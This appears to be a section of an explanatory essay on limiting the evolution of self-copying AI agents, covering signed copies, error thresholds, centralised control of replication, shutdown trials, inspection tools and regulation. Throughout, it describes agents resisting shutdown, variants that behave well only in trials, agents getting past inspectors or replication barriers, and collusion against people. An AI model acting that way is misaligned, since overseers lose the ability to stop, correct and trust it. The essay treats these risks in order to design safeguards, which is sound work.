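Evolution requires variation, heredity and differences in fitness, so removing any one of them would stop it. But agents are useful partly because they change and because people copy the ones that do well, so each of these remedies would take away something their owners want.

### Exact copying

In guidelines that grew out of a 1999 workshop on nanotechnology, the Foresight Institute asked designers of self-copying molecular machines to keep all copied information free of errors, and to encrypt any blueprint a machine carries so that a copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A small error in an unencrypted blueprint can produce a slightly different machine that copies itself faster, which selection would favour. Encryption prevents this because a machine built from a scrambled blueprint doesn't work.

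*Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes redundancy and error-correcting codes for the same purpose. Suppose a blueprint has 1,000 units, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a copying error. About 37 per cent of copies are then exact (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If the machine stores every unit three times and uses the majority version, about 99.7 per cent are exact.

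A developer can attach a digital signature to an agent's files and have the computer refuse to run any version that doesn't match it. The agent must not be able to change this check, because a program that can modify itself can also rewrite its own safeguards, as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* points out.

Perfect copying still allows a good deal of evolution. In the earlier example, evasive agents took over a company's population in about 180 periods even though every copy was exact, so a signature check would not have slowed them.

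Copying errors are also not the main source of variation in agents. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a single run. If such an agent then copies itself, exact copying prevents accidental changes but also ensures that the copy inherits every deliberate revision.

A developer could require a new signature for each revision. This would work, but someone would have to review every note the agent wrote, and an agent that can't keep notes is less useful. Exact copying also preserves whatever traits a lineage already has, as in Hintze's populations that stopped evolving, so a lineage that resists shutdown would keep resisting it.

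### The error threshold

Copying can also be too inaccurate for selection to work, and the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Let *Q* be the share of the best variant's copies that are exact, and *σ* the number of copies it makes for each one that a rival makes. If errors almost never recreate the best variant, it holds its place only when

*σQ* > 1.

With 1,000 units and an error rate of 0.001, *Q* is about 0.37, so the best variant must make more than 2.7 times as many copies as its rivals to survive. If it makes only twice as many, it produces about 0.74 exact copies for each copy they make, and its own faulty versions gradually replace it. A variant with a 4 per cent advantage could survive only if the error rate were below about 1 in 25,000.

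Doctors already treat COVID-19 with molnupiravir, a drug that works by adding errors to the virus's RNA as the virus copies it. A company could similarly add small errors to its agents' prompts and notes each time it copied them.

However, the threshold depends on how much information a trait needs. A complicated skill might take up all 1,000 units, while an instruction to stay in operation might take up only ten. About 99 per cent of copies would have those ten units intact, so an advantage of just over 1 per cent would preserve the instruction. The errors would therefore ruin the agents' work long before they removed their drive to persist. Agents could also undo most of the damage by storing their notes in triplicate.

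### Central control of copying

A different approach is to let agents vary but control who may copy them. In their April 2026 paper *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material. The Brighter Side of News reports that they want a person to approve any step an agent takes to deploy or host itself, and developers to record and review where adapters and merged models come from. They also recommend licences, staged releases and audits. Above all, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, humans must control reproduction centrally, and their control must be "absolute and complete".

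These measures are so demanding because imperfect control favours the agents that escape it. The Foresight Institute similarly observed that a ban on a technology that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore the ban.

Control does not have to be perfect to make escaped lines die out, though. If each agent would leave *R* copies when nobody interfered, people have to prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those copies. This is about 17 per cent when *R* is 1.2, 90 per cent when it is 10 and 99 per cent when it is 100. A more serious danger is a variant that can get past the control and pass the method on to its copies. Several barriers make this much less likely if they are independent, which they are not if one stolen password opens them all. If one variant in a thousand can beat each of three independent barriers, only one in a billion can beat all three.

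Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes a barrier that suits AI well, in which the machine carries no instructions of its own and has to receive them by encrypted broadcast. Many AI agents already work somewhat like this, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Such an agent can copy its notes and code to another computer, but the copy stops working if the developer refuses its requests. This barrier does not exist for models with open weights.

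*Instrumental succession* recommends allowing AI to improve itself with humans in the loop, then planning how and when to move people out of particular oversight roles. It warns against unnecessary technical blocks on AI capabilities and argues that rules should cover the conduct of companies and states as well as their systems. The last point is sensible, because companies decide whether to let agents copy themselves. But moving people out of oversight shifts a population of agents from breeding towards an ecosystem, unless people keep control of copying until the end of the transition.

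### Changing what selection rewards

Hendrycks would work on agents' motives, on constraints inside them and on the institutions around them.

To shape agents' motives, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an agent simulates delegates for several moral theories, in proportion to how likely people think each theory is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent follows the result. This could prevent an agent from taking one value to an extreme, but it doesn't make the agent fitter. Hendrycks expects that agents able to edit their own values might come to value fitness directly, and that these would displace agents with other concerns.

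His main internal constraint is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. An agent without the module has more options, so selection will favour removing it wherever immoral actions benefit the agent and go unpunished.

The most direct remedy is to select for docility, which Daniel never tries in "Crystal Nights". A company could breed agents to accept shutdown. Permanently shutting down the agents that accept would remove the variants it wants, so it would have to hold trial shutdowns, restart the agents that accept and make extra copies of them. An agent that accepted the end of one copy would then help its lineage.

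In the earlier example, the growth factor was 1.02 for compliant agents and 1.06 for evasive ones. Suppose that each period the company now makes extra copies of 5 per cent of the agents that pass its trials, and that a third variant behaves perfectly in trials but evades the real clean-up program.

| Variant | Growth factor without trials | Growth factor with trials |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1.02 | 1.07 |
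| Openly evasive | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Evasive, but passes trials | 1.06 | 1.11 |

With the trials, openly evasive agents lose to compliant ones. But a variant that only appears compliant also collects the reward, and it outcompetes both. If it starts at 0.1 per cent of a population of compliant agents, it makes up half the population after about 190 periods, only slightly later than the evasive agents did without trials.

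Hendrycks gives a human example of the same mistake. The US government wanted to reward clean cars, but it was rewarding cars that passed its emissions tests. Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during the tests than on the road.

The company could make trials and real shutdowns look the same, and decide only afterwards which agents to restart. An agent that evaded real shutdowns would then fail trials too. This should work for routine shutdowns, but the permanent retirement of a whole lineage is harder to rehearse. A capable agent might work out that the retirement was real from the news that its developer had released a replacement.

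Companies could rely less on agents' behaviour if they could also inspect their internal workings. Hendrycks recommends tools for reading a network's plans, including other networks that inspect it automatically. But if a company copies only agents that pass inspection, it also selects for any trait that helps agents get past the inspectors. Hendrycks thinks one such trait might be self-deception, in which an agent sincerely believes that its dangerous plan is safe. A company could keep one inspection method out of its breeding decisions and use it only to check whether the others still work.

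Designers could also make shutdown independent of what an agent wants. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* acknowledges that an agent designed to protect its own viability may treat an authorised stop as a threat and resist it. It proposes a stop that the deployer sets and that the agent's learning can't change. This removes one way for a single agent to resist, but a copy running on somebody else's computer may not have the stop.

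### Ending the competition

All these remedies put careful developers at a disadvantage if others do without them. Hendrycks imagines a country at war whose leaders believe they are certain to be defeated unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the weapons if they do. They might well take the risk, and so might their opponents.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argues that competition could eliminate most of what people value even if nobody wanted that. He imagines digital minds that devote nothing to play, art or affection because these don't help them multiply. In a bleaker version, the minds have handed so much of their thinking to specialised modules that nobody is conscious any more. People could try to prevent such minds from arising, or use taxes and subsidies to make them less successful.

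Either policy has to cover everyone. Suppose 99 per cent of an economy belongs to people who spend part of their income on things they enjoy, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The other 1 per cent belongs to agents that reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. After about 470 years, the two groups are equally rich. Bostrom therefore thinks only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine.

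His argument is sound if the growth rates stay different for ever and the groups share one world. But the remedy could do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. Hendrycks warns that a regime with advanced AI could watch its population closely and build its own values into the system, making them nearly impossible to change. Even a well-meaning power could make today's moral mistakes permanent. He notes that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected the prejudices of that decade. A country with a bad policy may lose out to its neighbours, but a singleton would face no such competition.

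A singleton would not end selection completely either, because it would consist of many departments, people and AI agents. Those that made themselves hard to remove would tend to last. Hendrycks observes that company departments already have an incentive to preserve themselves and make the rest of the company depend on them.

His own proposal is less centralised. Many AI agents would join with people against any agent that tried to dominate the rest, much as human groups have resisted would-be tyrants. He calls this an "AI Leviathan". It would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others combined, and collusion among the agents against people would be catastrophic. He thinks people might prevent collusion by making the agents' propagation depend on human beings, but expects that agents could eventually evolve a way round this too.

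International agreements could also limit competition without a world government. Jacobstein notes that states massively violated the biological weapons treaty from the start, but that cooperation on nuclear weapons has been partly effective, helped by the scarcity of the raw materials. Capable AI agents resemble the nuclear case as long as they need scarce, expensive chips. If they become able to run on ordinary computers, an agreement will be much harder to enforce.

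### Rules on self-copying AI

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks. The assessment would check each system for the five properties described earlier, from starting new instances to acting on the outside world.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. They could release a system only if it met certain conditions:

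- It can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a signature that the developer can revoke.
- It runs in an isolated environment, and an independent log records its riskier uses of tools.
- It passes shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions unlike those it has met before.

The lineage records may be the most valuable part. Without them, a company could see that its agents were becoming harder to stop, but it couldn't calculate whether agents that resist shutdown leave more successors and whether those successors inherit the resistance, the quantities needed for the Price equation.

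Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they give no figure for how much copying or inheritance is too much. An assessment of one product could also miss evolution across products. For example, someone might copy a prompt from one company's agent into another's and improve it there, even if neither agent could copy itself.

They say that many current frameworks, including the EU's AI Act of 2024, do not identify the point at which a system becomes a population of agents under selection. However, Recital 110 of the Act lists models making copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and Article 55 requires providers of models in the Act's systemic-risk category to assess and reduce such risks. A recital explains a law and does not impose a duty by itself, so Recital 110 does not ban self-copying.

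Google DeepMind included a related threshold in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. A model would reach it by being able to acquire resources by itself and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. Like the recital, the threshold covers a model's ability to copy itself, but not whether the copies differ or which of them last.

Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, is more relevant to persistence. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* summarises it as requiring that a person be able to understand, monitor and interrupt the system. That covers an agent whose operator knows where it is running, but to stop a lineage, the operator would also have to find the copies.
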